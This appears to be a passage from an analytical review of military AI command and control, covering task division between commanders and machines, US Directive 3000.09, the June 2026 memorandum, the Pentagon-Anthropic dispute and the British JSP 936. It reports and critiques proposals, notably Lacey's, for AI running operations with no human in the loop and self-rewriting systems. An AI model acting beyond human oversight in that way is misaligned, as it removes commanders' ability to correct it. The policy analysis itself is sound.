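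Hepworth and colleagues present the detour as the disciplined initiative a good human subordinate would show. It may well be, but the machine reads the intent correctly because they wrote the scene that way. A story can show that the idea is coherent, but not that a real system would behave this way. They also admit that nobody has yet worked out how to establish shared understanding between people and machines. Existing studies measure only the human side, while the machine's understanding is "neither measured, formalised, nor even defined". These gaps are hard to reconcile with a "yes" in the table.

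"Risk acceptance" also seems too generous. Machines are good at estimating a risk, which is a calculation, but accepting one means settling L and C and taking responsibility for the result. In the story, the commander does this by choosing the route.

The detour is the only example in the four models of a task changing hands during an operation. The vehicle takes on more authority by itself when its radio fails. This is probably right for a casualty on a forest track. But suppose the brigade's system may send one company north but must ask before sending the rest, and that it follows the same logic when its link fails. An enemy who wants the reserve out of the way could stage movement in the north and then jam the link. The jamming would cut off the one person who might suspect a trick, just as the machine gained authority. For a decision like this, a lost link should probably reduce the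 machine's authority.

Hepworth and colleagues argue that there is no responsibility gap, because a chain of human decisions always leads to the use of an autonomous system. But that chain can be long. If the battalion goes the wrong way, the programmer, the certifying officer and the brigade commander all made decisions, and a court or an army could not tell from this argument which of them should answer for it. Deveraux (2026), in a monograph for the US Army War College, asks policy-makers to define appropriate human judgement across the whole engagement process, which would at least show where along the chain to look.

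### Condensing reports and distilling guidance

The fourth model concerns what information each level of command receives. Matei and Reed (2025), in *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, start from research on information overload, which found that more information improves decisions up to a point and then makes them worse. They say mission command has always relied on an uneven flow of information, with plentiful detail going up from the field and short statements of intent coming down. They want AI to manage this unevenness deliberately.

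Condensation turns raw video, messages and sensor readings into structured records. Software labels vehicles and roads in images, and databases store the links between units, places and events. Distillation then uses these records to produce only what a particular commander needs, such as an answer to a question, a ranked list of plans or a two-line summary of forty reports about damaged bridges. Headquarters can search everything, while a tactical unit gets only what helps it act within the commander's intent.

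Matei and Reed describe a French design in which the commander steers the process by naming three to five critical information requirements. The design splits these into parts. Fixed rules trigger alerts for simple parts, such as whether a bridge is damaged. People working with machines assess harder ones, such as whether the enemy has changed its posture. Staff review the alerts for accuracy and adjust the thresholds.

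In the brigade, the commander might ask whether the enemy will attack the northern crossing before dawn. The software condenses several hundred reports into three signs of an attack, and the staff sees the 60 per cent figure. The reserve battalion receives one line telling it to be ready to move north by two o'clock. This would save a tired staff hours of work. But nobody asked about the south, so a few odd reports of engineers near the southern crossing may sit in the database without raising an alert. The battalion commander, with only that one line, cannot notice that anything is missing. A subordinate needs some information that seemed irrelevant when an order went out to recognise that the order no longer fits.

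Matei and Reed acknowledge that better data could tempt generals to micromanage, and that automation bias could leave the machine effectively in command. They reply that AI should inform commanders, who keep final authority, but they offer no check to ensure this. Another of their proposals works against this aim, because they expect AI to reduce the number of analysts who support senior staff officers, the people who might have read the southern reports.

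They also propose four measures of whether the system works: how much data arrives, how quickly software makes it usable, how long it takes to get from detection to action, and how much users trust the output. For the third, they cite a simulation at the US Military Academy in which AI aids cut the time from sensor to shooter by 30 per cent, from 11.0 to 7.7 minutes. For trust, they suggest tracking how often commanders adopt recommendations. None of these measures shows whether the recommendations were right. A staff that had stopped checking recommendations would score very well on the last two, because it would act quickly and adopt nearly all of them.

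### Whether commanders should withdraw to setting intent

Hepworth and colleagues would have the commander state the purpose of actions instead of supervising them. James Lacey, a professor at the Marine Corps War College, goes much further in *Humanity's Last Order* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). He expects AI to run military operations entirely, at least in the decisive early battles of wars after 2030, and argues that any country that keeps humans in or even on the loop will lose.

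His reasoning depends on AI that can match people at every cognitive task, or at least on a version specialised for war, which he considers inevitable and possibly very close. He expects that once both sides have it, millions of software agents and drones will act faster than any person can follow, and a side that pauses for human approval will be destroyed during the pause. People must therefore do their thinking beforehand. Staff officers and AI would write a commander's intent, likely tens of thousands of pages long, and test it in thousands of simulations. The commander would then give it to the machines and issue no further orders. If a swarm of 10,000 drones with ten targets lost 1,000 drones attacking the first target, software agents would reassign the rest, and agents with higher authority could overrule those decisions. Any moral limits would have to be in the text, because the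 system would supply none.

Lacey reserves only the decision to start a war for humans, because false alarms have nearly caused nuclear war before. Yet he also wants systems to defend themselves without authorisation if an enemy attacks first. Such a system has to judge whether an attack has begun, and the false alarms were errors in that same judgement. If the system is wrong, it will in practice have started the war.

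The document is also too long. At tens of thousands of pages, it is closer to a very detailed plan than to a statement of intent, so Moltke's warning about plans applies to it. Lacey expects the systems to rewrite themselves during the fighting, so by the first evening untested software would be carrying out the intent. He concedes that the systems might collapse when they meet something outside their training data. An enemy would look for that weakness, and no human would be watching the systems under Lacey's scheme.

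AI is improving so quickly that doubting it will become so capable is a poor reply to Lacey. The argument from speed is also correct for some decisions, but it depends on how much of the total time the human takes up. If the brigade commander spends ten minutes on a move that lasts three hours, the operation takes about 5 per cent longer. But an operator who spends ten seconds approving a shot at a drone that will arrive in fifteen has used two-thirds of the available time. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* makes this narrower argument about a specific class of decisions, in which the gap in speed between attack and defence decides the outcome and human review can be both a safeguard and a handicap.

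Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Lacey. The OODA loop is the strategist John Boyd's model of decision-making as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Armies usually take it to mean that the faster side wins, but Johnson argues that Boyd cared most about orientation, the understanding people bring from experience, culture and earlier events, without which observations mean little. AI infers from past data, and in war the data are often sparse or false and the situation new. People can still guess at the best explanation for something they have never seen.

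Johnson's more original claim is that armies will be unable to leave prediction to machines and judgement to people, or to confine AI to small tactical decisions. Tired officers defer to the machine, governments fear that their rivals will move first, and tactical decisions can have strategic effects. The more AI an army uses, the more it needs commanders who can deal with surprises. In the brigade, p is a prediction while L and C are judgements, but after weeks of good forecasts the staff may start to treat "60 per cent" as an instruction to move.

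Some of Johnson's argument is dated, because he wrote about narrow systems trained on fixed data, whereas US targeting software now includes a general-purpose language model, as Lacey notes. Johnson also doesn't show that people do better in new situations, saying only that their mix of experience, emotion and luck gives them "a sporting chance". The point about boundaries holds up better, because it rests on how people and institutions behave, and better software may make people defer more. StrategyPage's *Book Review* of a work by the war scholar Anthony King reports an even firmer view, that a human will always make the final decision, though Lacey's scheme shows that someone could at least design a command in which no human does.

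Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, argues from his own mistake. In August 2009 he was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, and his snipers reported movement, which his machine-gun team confirmed. He authorised them to fire, and they hit the wrong place. Two Rangers were wounded, one of whom nearly lost his eyesight. Ramos told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his.

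He concludes that machines should inform such decisions and never make them. He argues that soldiers in close ground combat have to read intent from context. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and software that matches patterns in pixels does not understand the difference. In his view, more data will not fix this, because the software lacks judgement.

The episode supports only part of that. Human judgement failed even though the sensors were good, the soldiers were elite and every source agreed. Ramos says that AI which flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, which is a good argument for a machine whose output can contradict its commander's judgement. The episode does not show that a machine would have chosen worse, but it does show a person taking responsibility within moments, which no software can do.

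Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, over open ocean and in structured airspace, where he thinks sensors can easily tell objects apart. Patriot's two shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 2003 suggest otherwise. The amount of clutter matters less than whether the enemy looks different from everyone else to the sensor.

### Who moves a task, and on what evidence

A brigade that adopted any of these schemes would still have to decide when to let its warning system move the reserve rather than only advise on it, and when to withdraw that permission. The proposals only partly address these decisions.

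| Proposal | What changes the division | Who changes it | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annett and Giordano | Mission and risk | Not stated | Not stated |
| Combes | Trust earned in training and exercises | Not stated | Certification, with no pass mark |
| Hepworth and colleagues | The commander's limits, or a lost link | The commander, or the machine itself | Prior certification, then the machine's reading of intent |
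| Matei and Reed | Review of alerts | Commanders and staff | Alert accuracy, with no set standard |
| Johnson | Change in the strategic environment | Humans, with no post named | Not stated |
| Lacey | Losses and opportunities in battle | Software agents with higher authority | Simulations before the war |

The evidence may be harder to supply than the name. Suppose the system has issued 20 warnings and an attack followed 14 of them, a success rate of 70 per cent. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly lie between about 46 and 88 per cent (a 95 per cent confidence interval). That record is good enough if the brigade needs only a 25 per cent chance of an attack to justify a move, but if it needs 75 per cent, there are too few cases to tell whether the system meets that threshold. An update to the software may also make the old cases a poor guide.

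The record can also mislead. If a warning sends the reserve north and the enemy sees it arrive and calls off the attack, the log shows a false alarm. A list of warnings also omits any attack the system missed, so someone has to keep a separate list of attacks. A brigade could avoid the first problem by recording the system's forecasts for some months while the staff decides without seeing them. The brigade could also feed the system staged deceptions in exercises, since an enemy who learns what triggers the reserve will try to trigger it.

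None of the proposals addresses whether moving a task towards the machine should be harder than moving it back, though there is a good case that it should be. For example, the brigade commander, who will answer for the reserve, could be the only person allowed to let the system move it. The permission would be in writing and cover a stated period and software version. Any watch officer who sees something wrong, such as a lost link or a forecast that contradicts the drone video, could withdraw it immediately. The drawback is that a nervous watch officer will sometimes withdraw permission for no good reason, and the reserve will leave ten minutes late.

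## The US directive on autonomy in weapons

Since 2012, the United States has had a written rule on who may let a weapon select its own targets. Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued the rule, Directive 3000.09, that November, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The directive takes most of these decisions away from commanders in the field, so a general who wants software to choose what a weapon attacks usually needs the approval of three senior officials in Washington.

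The Department of Defense reissued its directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2023, and this is the latest public version. The text grew from 15 pages to 24, according to the trade publication Breaking Defense. The new version added a flowchart, the department's ethical principles for AI, and a working group that advises the services on whether a weapon needs senior review. One official called the reissue "a clarification, not a major change", according to a Department of Defense article from the time.

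### Three categories of weapon

The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target.

| Category | What the weapon does | What the operator does | Senior review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Engages only what an operator has selected | Selects single targets or a specific group | No |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | Selects and engages targets | Watches, and can stop an engagement | Yes, apart from some defensive uses |
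| Autonomous, unsupervised | Selects and engages targets | Activates it | Yes, apart from non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment |

Under this scheme, a weapon supervised by a human on the loop is still an autonomous weapon.

The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a type of target, such as a model of tank. Semi-autonomous weapons also include homing missiles that find their target after launch, as long as crews follow procedures that maximize the chance that the seeker will detect only the selected targets when it switches on.

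A weapon stays semi-autonomous if nobody intends it to work autonomously, even if its software could. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones. They can recognise and track targets and coordinate attacks by themselves, but the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator still decided on each engagement. Making such a drone autonomous might take little engineering, in which case the approval rule is the main barrier.

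### Senior review and its exemptions

An autonomous weapon that needs senior review goes through it twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff conduct the first review. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

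In the earlier review, the officials check that the design lets people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", keeps each engagement within the time and area the commander intended, and accounts for risks to anything that is not a target. Before fielding, they look for proof such as realistic tests against enemy countermeasures and a completed legal review, as well as trained operators and monitoring that would detect changes in the data or surroundings.

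Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review. Supervised weapons are also exempt when they defend deployed uncrewed vehicles, or when they defend crewed platforms and staffed installations against sudden or massed attacks. In both cases, the supervised weapons may target only "materiel", meaning equipment rather than people.

The exemption makes sense for a ship with a dozen missiles coming at it, but it also appears to cover Patriot and Aegis in their automatic modes. The Patriot battery that shot down the F/A-18 in 2003 had mistaken it for a missile. Because the exemption is based on the weapon's intended target, it does not account for the risk to friendly crews and civilians when the weapon misidentifies what it is shooting at.

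The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. A legislative provision summarised by the Emerging Technology Observatory requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any waiver. The notice must give the reason and expected duration, and may include a classified annex. The Pentagon tells the public much less. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) quotes a spokesperson who would not discuss the review of any particular weapon, so outsiders cannot count how many weapons have passed, failed or bypassed the review process.

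### Testing duties and the people who use the weapons

The testing rules also cover exempt weapons. Developers have to show that a weapon works in realistic conditions against an adaptive enemy, and look for unexpected behaviour. For systems with AI, testers also confirm that engineers can reprogram the algorithms quickly. After the first round of operational tests, further changes need testing to make sure they have not weakened the system's critical safety features.

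The senior officials must review a previously approved autonomous weapon again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those they approved. This partly addresses the concern about retrained models in the discussion of Patriot and Aegis, since a new version at least gets new tests. But the directive does not define how much retraining counts as substantial, and a program office that retrains a model every month has a strong incentive to call each change small.

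The directive sets no fixed standard for reliability either. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds.

Anyone who authorises or directs the use of the weapon, or operates it, must act with appropriate care and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement. The services certify that operators have the training to exercise judgement. Interfaces must make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system performs, a distinction the Patriot standby order had obscured.

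Combatant commanders, the senior officers who run US operations in a region or a field such as cyber, also may not use or modify a weapon in a way that takes it outside the exemptions without the senior approvals. The directive is thus clearer than any of the four proposed models about who can move target selection to a machine. It requires no approval to return target selection to a human, so a commander can always demand more human control than the directive does.

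The directive is vaguer about how much time an operator needs. A weapon can meet the interface rules and still leave an operator only ten seconds to judge a target. The relevant measurement is the share of a machine's errors that trained operators catch at realistic speed. Reviewers could ask for it, but no clause requires them to.

### Why "appropriate" has no definition

The omission was deliberate. In a 2016 statement that Just Security describes, the US mission to the United Nations explained that the right level of human judgment depends on the weapon's function, the environment in which it operates, the time available and the ways it might fail. A rule that a person must approve every shot would leave a ship defenceless against a salvo of missiles, while a rule loose enough for the ship would permit far too much in a city. The standard also does not require constant control of a weapon,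 so a commander can exercise judgment beforehand by choosing where and when to switch it on.

Human Rights Watch (2023) called the reissued directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security risks of autonomous weapons. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* says that neither version of the directive makes clear what an "appropriate" level of human judgment is, and that high-level officials can waive the review meant to apply this standard. Many states and campaigners prefer to require meaningful human control, though Just Security finds that term equally ambiguous.

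Flexibility is justified to the extent that one level of human judgment cannot suit every weapon, but the department could still set a level for each class of weapon or publish examples of what passed and what failed. Courts clarify vague words such as "reasonable" through public decisions. Under the directive, three officials decide what "appropriate" means for each weapon and the department keeps their decisions to itself, so neither a lieutenant nor an ally can learn the standard from past cases.

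The wording has another gap, because designers must build a weapon that *allows* people to exercise judgement, and a weapon can meet that requirement even when nobody exercises any.

Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argued that a January 2026 Pentagon memo on AI had apparently removed the requirement for appropriate human judgment. It is unclear whether the memo did so, because the directive was still in place that summer, when the White House ordered an update to it and a Senate committee described its own proposal in the same words.

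### A swarm and a scattered formation

A hypothetical case in Just Security shows where the directive's categories become uncertain. A reconnaissance aircraft detects a formation of enemy tanks, and 20 minutes later a brigade launches a drone swarm against it. The commander has selected a specific target group, so the swarm is a semi-autonomous weapon and needs no senior review. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover, and it is unclear whether the swarm should look for them one by one.

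If the formation had driven two kilometres up the road together, the commander's choice would still cover it. That choice would probably also cover the tanks if they had scattered while a surveillance drone followed each one, because each would still be a vehicle that the commander had picked out. The problem arises when the brigade loses track of them, because the swarm then has to search for things that look like enemy tanks, and under the directive a type of target is not a specific target group.

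Some invented numbers show how quickly the original choice loses its hold. Let n be the number of tanks in the formation, v their speed, t the time since anyone last saw them, and r the number per square kilometre of other vehicles that the software would take for enemy tanks. These might belong to another enemy unit or to a friendly one, or might be bulldozers. If the swarm searches everywhere the tanks could have reached, then:

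Share of detections that belong to the formation = n / (n + r × π × (v × t)²)

Suppose a commander chooses ten tanks that can travel 30 kilometres in an hour. At launch, 20 minutes after the sighting, they could be anywhere within 10 kilometres of where they were sighted, an area of about 314 square kilometres. If that area holds five other tank-like vehicles, 10 of the 15 possible detections are the commander's tanks. The flight takes another 20 minutes, which doubles the radius and quadruples the area. At the same density, the larger area holds 20 other vehicles, and only 10 of the 30 possible detections are the commander's tanks.

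The calculation assumes that the vehicles are evenly spread and equally easy to find, which real ones would not be. It also leaves out what surrounds them. The commander approved a strike on tanks in one place, and perhaps checked that no houses stood nearby. One of those tanks may since have parked beside a clinic, and nobody has judged whether to attack it there.

A smaller search area would reduce the number of wrong vehicles, but "any tank in this box" still describes a type of target rather than specific tanks. Just Security considers it uncertain whether the swarm may keep searching, but the directive's text is better read as forbidding it, at least for a semi-autonomous weapon. A weapon that selects individual tanks itself is autonomous and would need senior approval for that use. If a weapon cannot complete an engagement as its commander intended, the directive also requires it to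 stop or get further input from an operator. If the enemy has jammed the link, the swarm cannot get that input and has to stop.

As a result, the brigade may lose its drones while the tanks survive. Some officers would call the search a longer version of what a homing missile does, since the missile also picks its target from whatever its seeker detects. The two differ in degree, and the directive sets no numerical threshold between them. A commander can settle some of this before launch by ordering the drones to attack only tanks that a sensor has tracked continuously, within a stated area and time, and otherwise to return. Without such an order, according to Just Security, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible for an unlawful strike on a tank the swarm found later.

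### What the June 2026 memorandum orders

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which replaced a Biden-era memorandum on AI in national security. It orders the Secretary of War, the administration's name for the Secretary of Defense, to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, points out that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle.

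The deadline for updating the directive was 3 September 2026, but no update was public by early December. The Pentagon may have finished one without releasing it, although it cleared the 2023 version for public release. Until a new text appears, outsiders can hold the Pentagon only to the 2023 version.

The memorandum only outlines what the update should contain. AI systems must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, where "controllable" means that people can monitor and correct a system. The update must also ensure that AI systems respect the chain of command. The memorandum does not use the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", so it neither protects nor abolishes that standard.

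Commanders and heads of agencies are to remain "responsible and accountable" at every level of command. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office that handled the directive's 2023 reissue, welcomes this. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, written with Nguyen, he finds more continuity than change from the Biden memorandum but doubts whether people will trust this White House to carry out the policy. The obligations the clause refers to, however, concern only free speech, ideological bias, surveillance, privacy and civil liberties. A commander's responsibility for a mistaken strike still rests on military law and the existing directive.

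Annual review suits the technology better than the ten-year gap between the directive's first two versions. It could also make the rules less stable, since each review could loosen them as well as correct them. In a June 2026 letter about the directive, Senator Gallego (2026) asked whether the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had staff dedicated to reducing civilian harm during the development, testing and fielding of autonomous weapons. The annual review would be a good time for the Pentagon to answer such questions publicly, but the memorandum does not require it to publish the results.

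### Extending the directive to planning software

The directive applies only to weapons. It does not cover software that draws up a target list for a bomber, even if the list largely determines what the bomber hits. In Talbert's scene of the targeting screen, the directive would cover the missile but not the program that highlighted the building.

On 5 June 2026, the House Armed Services Committee approved a version of the 2027 defence authorisation bill that would require the Pentagon to write guidelines for AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions associated with the employment of force". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* lists planning, target development, matching weapons to targets, and engagement recommendations among the uses the guidelines would cover.

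Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told the magazine that this would be a "big change", and connected it to the use of AI for strike planning in the Iran war. He said a conventional planning group has built-in checks because people with different expertise work on the plan together, but it is almost impossible to see how an AI system reached its answer. William Bender, a retired Air Force general, supported oversight but worried that Congress and the Pentagon would be slow to loosen restrictions as the software improved.

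CSIS goes further and argues that the software connecting the steps from detection to strike should itself count as a weapon system. That change alone would not subject planning software to senior review if a human still gave approval. The software would fall into the directive's semi-autonomous category, which already includes weapons that cue potential targets to an operator, provided the operator makes the selection. The testing duties would apply, which would be a real gain, but nobody would have to check whether the operator saw enough information to disagree. The House wording is more promising because it covers software that materially influences a decision, even if a human approves the result. "Materially" will need a definition, or program offices will argue that their tools only inform decisions.

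The Senate Armed Services Committee took a different approach in its own bill, which would write the directive's review process into law and specify more of what human judgment requires, according to Liang (2026) in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Systems would need means of supervision and termination, a fallback to manual control, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. The Pentagon would also have to keep a repository of failures and near misses, which could supply some of the evidence that the four proposed models lacked. Liang notes that the testing office that would check all this faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

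Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that by mid-October the full House had passed its bill and the Senate's was out of committee. The House committee released a final text of 4,110 pages on 8 December. That evening, Smith (2026) reported in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* that the two chambers still appeared to be on different paths, with the Senate wanting to combine the bill with other legislation. Smith does not mention the directive, and it remains unclear whether the clause on planning software, which is still a proposal and not binding, survived the negotiations.

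### The Pentagon and Anthropic

All these rules rest on the assumption that the government decides how to use what it buys. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, challenged that assumption in early 2026. On 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its contract's bans on using Claude in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance within the United States. On 27 February, Hegseth directed that the company be designated a supply-chain risk. Croxton (2026) notes in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* that this label more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments.

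The government's case rests on the chain of command. Voters can remove a president, and a president can remove a general, but neither can remove the head of a private company. A commander also cannot depend on a tool that its maker might withdraw during an operation. NSPM-11 therefore directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that US forces rely on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, with exceptions of up to a year.

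Grantham-Philips (2026), in *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum*, reported for the Associated Press that Anthropic drew its line at weapons that select and engage targets with no human involvement, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has repeatedly voiced ethical concerns about unchecked government use of AI. There is also a practical argument for letting a supplier set limits, since a developer may know better than its customer where a model is unreliable. And "any lawful use" is a weak limit when the department interprets the law for itself and can rewrite its own directive, and when the deputy secretary can waive the review but could not waive a limit in a contract.

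The dispute combines two powers that are easier to judge separately. A supplier's ability to switch off or alter a model in service is hard to defend, because an unannounced change would undermine the testing on which the directive depends. A contract term that both sides accept in advance is easier to defend, because it does not interrupt operations and a government that dislikes it can buy from another supplier. The Pentagon signed a deal with OpenAI soon after the designation.

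Contract terms can be unclear in the field because the directive counts supervised weapons as autonomous, while a company may mean only weapons without any human involvement. If the swarm over the scattered tanks ran on a commercial model, the brigade would need to know before the flight which definition applied. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, argues in the essay with Horowitz that Congress should have the authority to set such limits. This is the most convincing answer because a law would bind both the department and its suppliers, and everyone could read it before the operation began.

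The courts have ruled only on whether the government may apply the label. On 25 September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. In August, however, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Anthropic requested a rehearing of the appeals case on 13 October, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, 2026). As of mid-November, the appeals ruling stood.

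## The British rules for dependable AI and the Army's leadership guidance

The US directive covers weapons but not the software that shapes what a commander sees, while British rules cover both. The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), or Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, applies to all ministry staff who research, buy, test or use AI. A year later, the British Army's Centre for Army Leadership published an essay on leading with AI. JSP 936 sets out in some detail what a project team has to prove, but both texts give an officer in the field much less guidance on when to trust the result.

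### Where the British standard comes from

The Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) set five principles for military AI: consider its effects on people, keep humans responsible, make sure those involved understand it, reduce bias and harm, and demonstrate reliability. It also required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. A person could supervise such a weapon in real time or set its limits beforehand, as on a ship under attack from hypersonic weapons.

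JSP 936 extends the requirement for context-appropriate human involvement to AI in general and adds that its purpose is meaningful human control. The Cove gives the British standard as "appropriate human oversight", which is a fair paraphrase but omits "control". For each agreed use, a project must set out where people are involved and who is accountable. It must also analyse which functions belong to humans and which to the machine, and re-examine this division if the use changes. There is no minimum time for a human review.

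Drone Wars UK's *UK MoD awards 26 companies contracts to develop AI targeting system* calls the 2022 phrase "vague to the point of meaninglessness". The campaign group has a point, since the phrase covers both an officer who approves every strike and one who set the limits last month. According to Barrientos, in *UK Military Looks At Allowing Lethal Strikes With Zero Human Intervention*, Al Carns, as armed forces minister, suggested removing humans from targeting decisions in "exceptional circumstances". The phrase may cover even that. But the duty to write the arrangement down gives the phrase some content, because an investigator can compare that record with what the unit did.

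The ministry recognised in 2022 that software which sorts and filters information can blur responsibility, which is Talbert's worry about the targeting screen. In response, JSP 936 recommends that where AI advises an operator, the project identify other sources of information, to show how far the AI influences the decision. This is not compulsory, because JSP 936 uses "should" for recommendations and "must" for requirements.

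### Officers and risk ratings

JSP 936 covers image recognition for reconnaissance, software that develops courses of action, logistics planning, and language models in personnel offices. It excludes search engines, predictive text and low-risk office tools. A cover note makes even the compulsory parts less strict by describing the publication as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state". Teams that cannot yet comply are to understand the risk and plan how to comply.

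Each major defence organisation, such as the Army, must appoint a responsible AI senior officer, who makes sure its projects have suitable checks. Every year the organisation's board must send a statement of ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence, to the second permanent secretary, the civil servant in charge of AI policy. The level of approval a project needs depends on its ethical risk.

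| Risk rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Minor or moderate | The organisation itself, which may delegate the decision |
| Major | A defence-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments |
| Severe or critical | The second permanent secretary or, exceptionally, ministers |

Teams rate the risk that would remain with all controls "in place and working as intended". For decision-support software, the main control is often a human reviewer. Suppose a tool makes 100 errors and the team assumes reviewers will catch 90. The remaining ten might justify a moderate rating, which lets a junior level of the organisation approve the project. If tired reviewers then catch only half the errors, 50 get through. JSP 936 requires teams to involve users in testing, but not to measure how many errors those users catch.

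### A tool that ranks reconnaissance reports

Suppose drones and patrols send a brigade 400 reports a night, but its intelligence staff can read only 80. The Army wants software that puts the most important reports first, and the ministry's procurement agency will buy it.

The senior responsible owner, the official who answers for the project, has to get legal advice and an ethical risk assessment at the start. If the team rates the risk as moderate because people still read the reports and make the decisions, the organisation can approve the project itself. If the top reports feed a targeting system, the rating could rise to major, and a defence-wide body would decide. *Supporting Resources*, a page that accompanies a set of AI ethics cards made with the ministry's research laboratory, says the ministry's risk assessment toolkit is not available to the general public, so outsiders cannot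 check which rating is right.

Next, the developers define the conditions the tool is designed for, such as open farmland in summer. They must keep separate data for training, testing and verification, and a separate team does the verification. The tests must cover borderline cases and show that the tool behaves safely outside its intended conditions. Whoever owns the risk judges whether the evidence is good enough.

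An acceptable target may be for the tool to do at least as well as the method it replaces. If ten of the 400 reports matter and the staff used to find six of them, a tool that gets eight into the top 80 meets that target. But if the two it misses are always about bridging equipment, the brigade will not anticipate a river crossing. The verification team would therefore need a separate score for each kind of report.

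When the procurement agency hands over the tool, the Army's responsible officer "must understand and accept the risk" of using it. Yet the Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a report on these officers' first year, describes their role as "strategic and facilitative, not operational or technical". The officers do not certify systems, so how well they judge the risk depends on the quality of the experts' advice.

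In the field, the intelligence officer chooses which reports to pass on and the commander decides what to do about them. JSP 936 requires someone to monitor the tool's performance and surroundings "at an appropriate rate". A system that goes outside acceptable bounds must come out of use until the appropriate level has reviewed it. If the brigade moves from farmland into a town, the tool has probably left the conditions it was tested for. JSP 936 does not name anyone in the brigade to make that judgement, so the brigade's own orders would have to name someone.

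Those orders could also require a sergeant to read 20 randomly chosen reports each night from the 320 that nobody else reads. If two of the 320 matter each night, the sergeant has about a 12 per cent chance of finding at least one on a given night and about an 84 per cent chance over two weeks. The check involves little work, but it could take weeks to reveal a problem.

Later, the supplier retrains the tool on reports from the town. Testers must check the old behaviour as well as the new. The team must also repeat the ethical risk assessment if the changes could alter the overall risk. But JSP 936 does not say who approves the new version for service.

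CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), by Di Cooke, proposes that contracts list what prompts a decision on retraining, such as declining performance, incident reports from operators or a change in surroundings. The responsible officer would decide on routine retraining and send material changes up the approval chain. A programme's technical authority could allow quicker requalification for routine updates. Under this scheme, the first move into a town would be a material change, while later retraining on reports from the same town would be routine.

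Replacing the model altogether is becoming easier too. The Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026) announced a £3.1 million contract with the British company Arondite on 2 December. The contract will let the armed forces swap AI models from many suppliers without replacing the underlying systems. The Royal Navy, 16 Air Assault Brigade and the UK Commando Force already use Arondite's platform. A swap that takes minutes would still need new tests under JSP 936, and units will be tempted to skip them.

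### What the Army asks of its leaders

*Leading in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Crilly, 2025) sets out five principles for officers, who should accept uncertainty while getting their data in order, treat AI as a partner that extends human abilities, learn by experimenting, set measurable goals, and imagine new ways of fighting. Crilly is an Army captain, and the essay, number 70 in the centre's Leadership Insight series, gives his own views, not Army policy.

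Crilly mentions creativity, strategic thinking, judgement, building trust and inspiring people as skills that remain human, though he never gives them as a single list. He concludes that leadership itself is not changing. Much of the essay uses business terms such as return on investment and "value drivers".

The most practical part is a set of four questions for leaders. What problem are they trying to solve? What data will the solution use? Who has the skills to deliver it? How will they measure success, including cost and time? These questions would help the Army decide whether to buy the reconnaissance tool, and the first might stop it from buying software it doesn't need.

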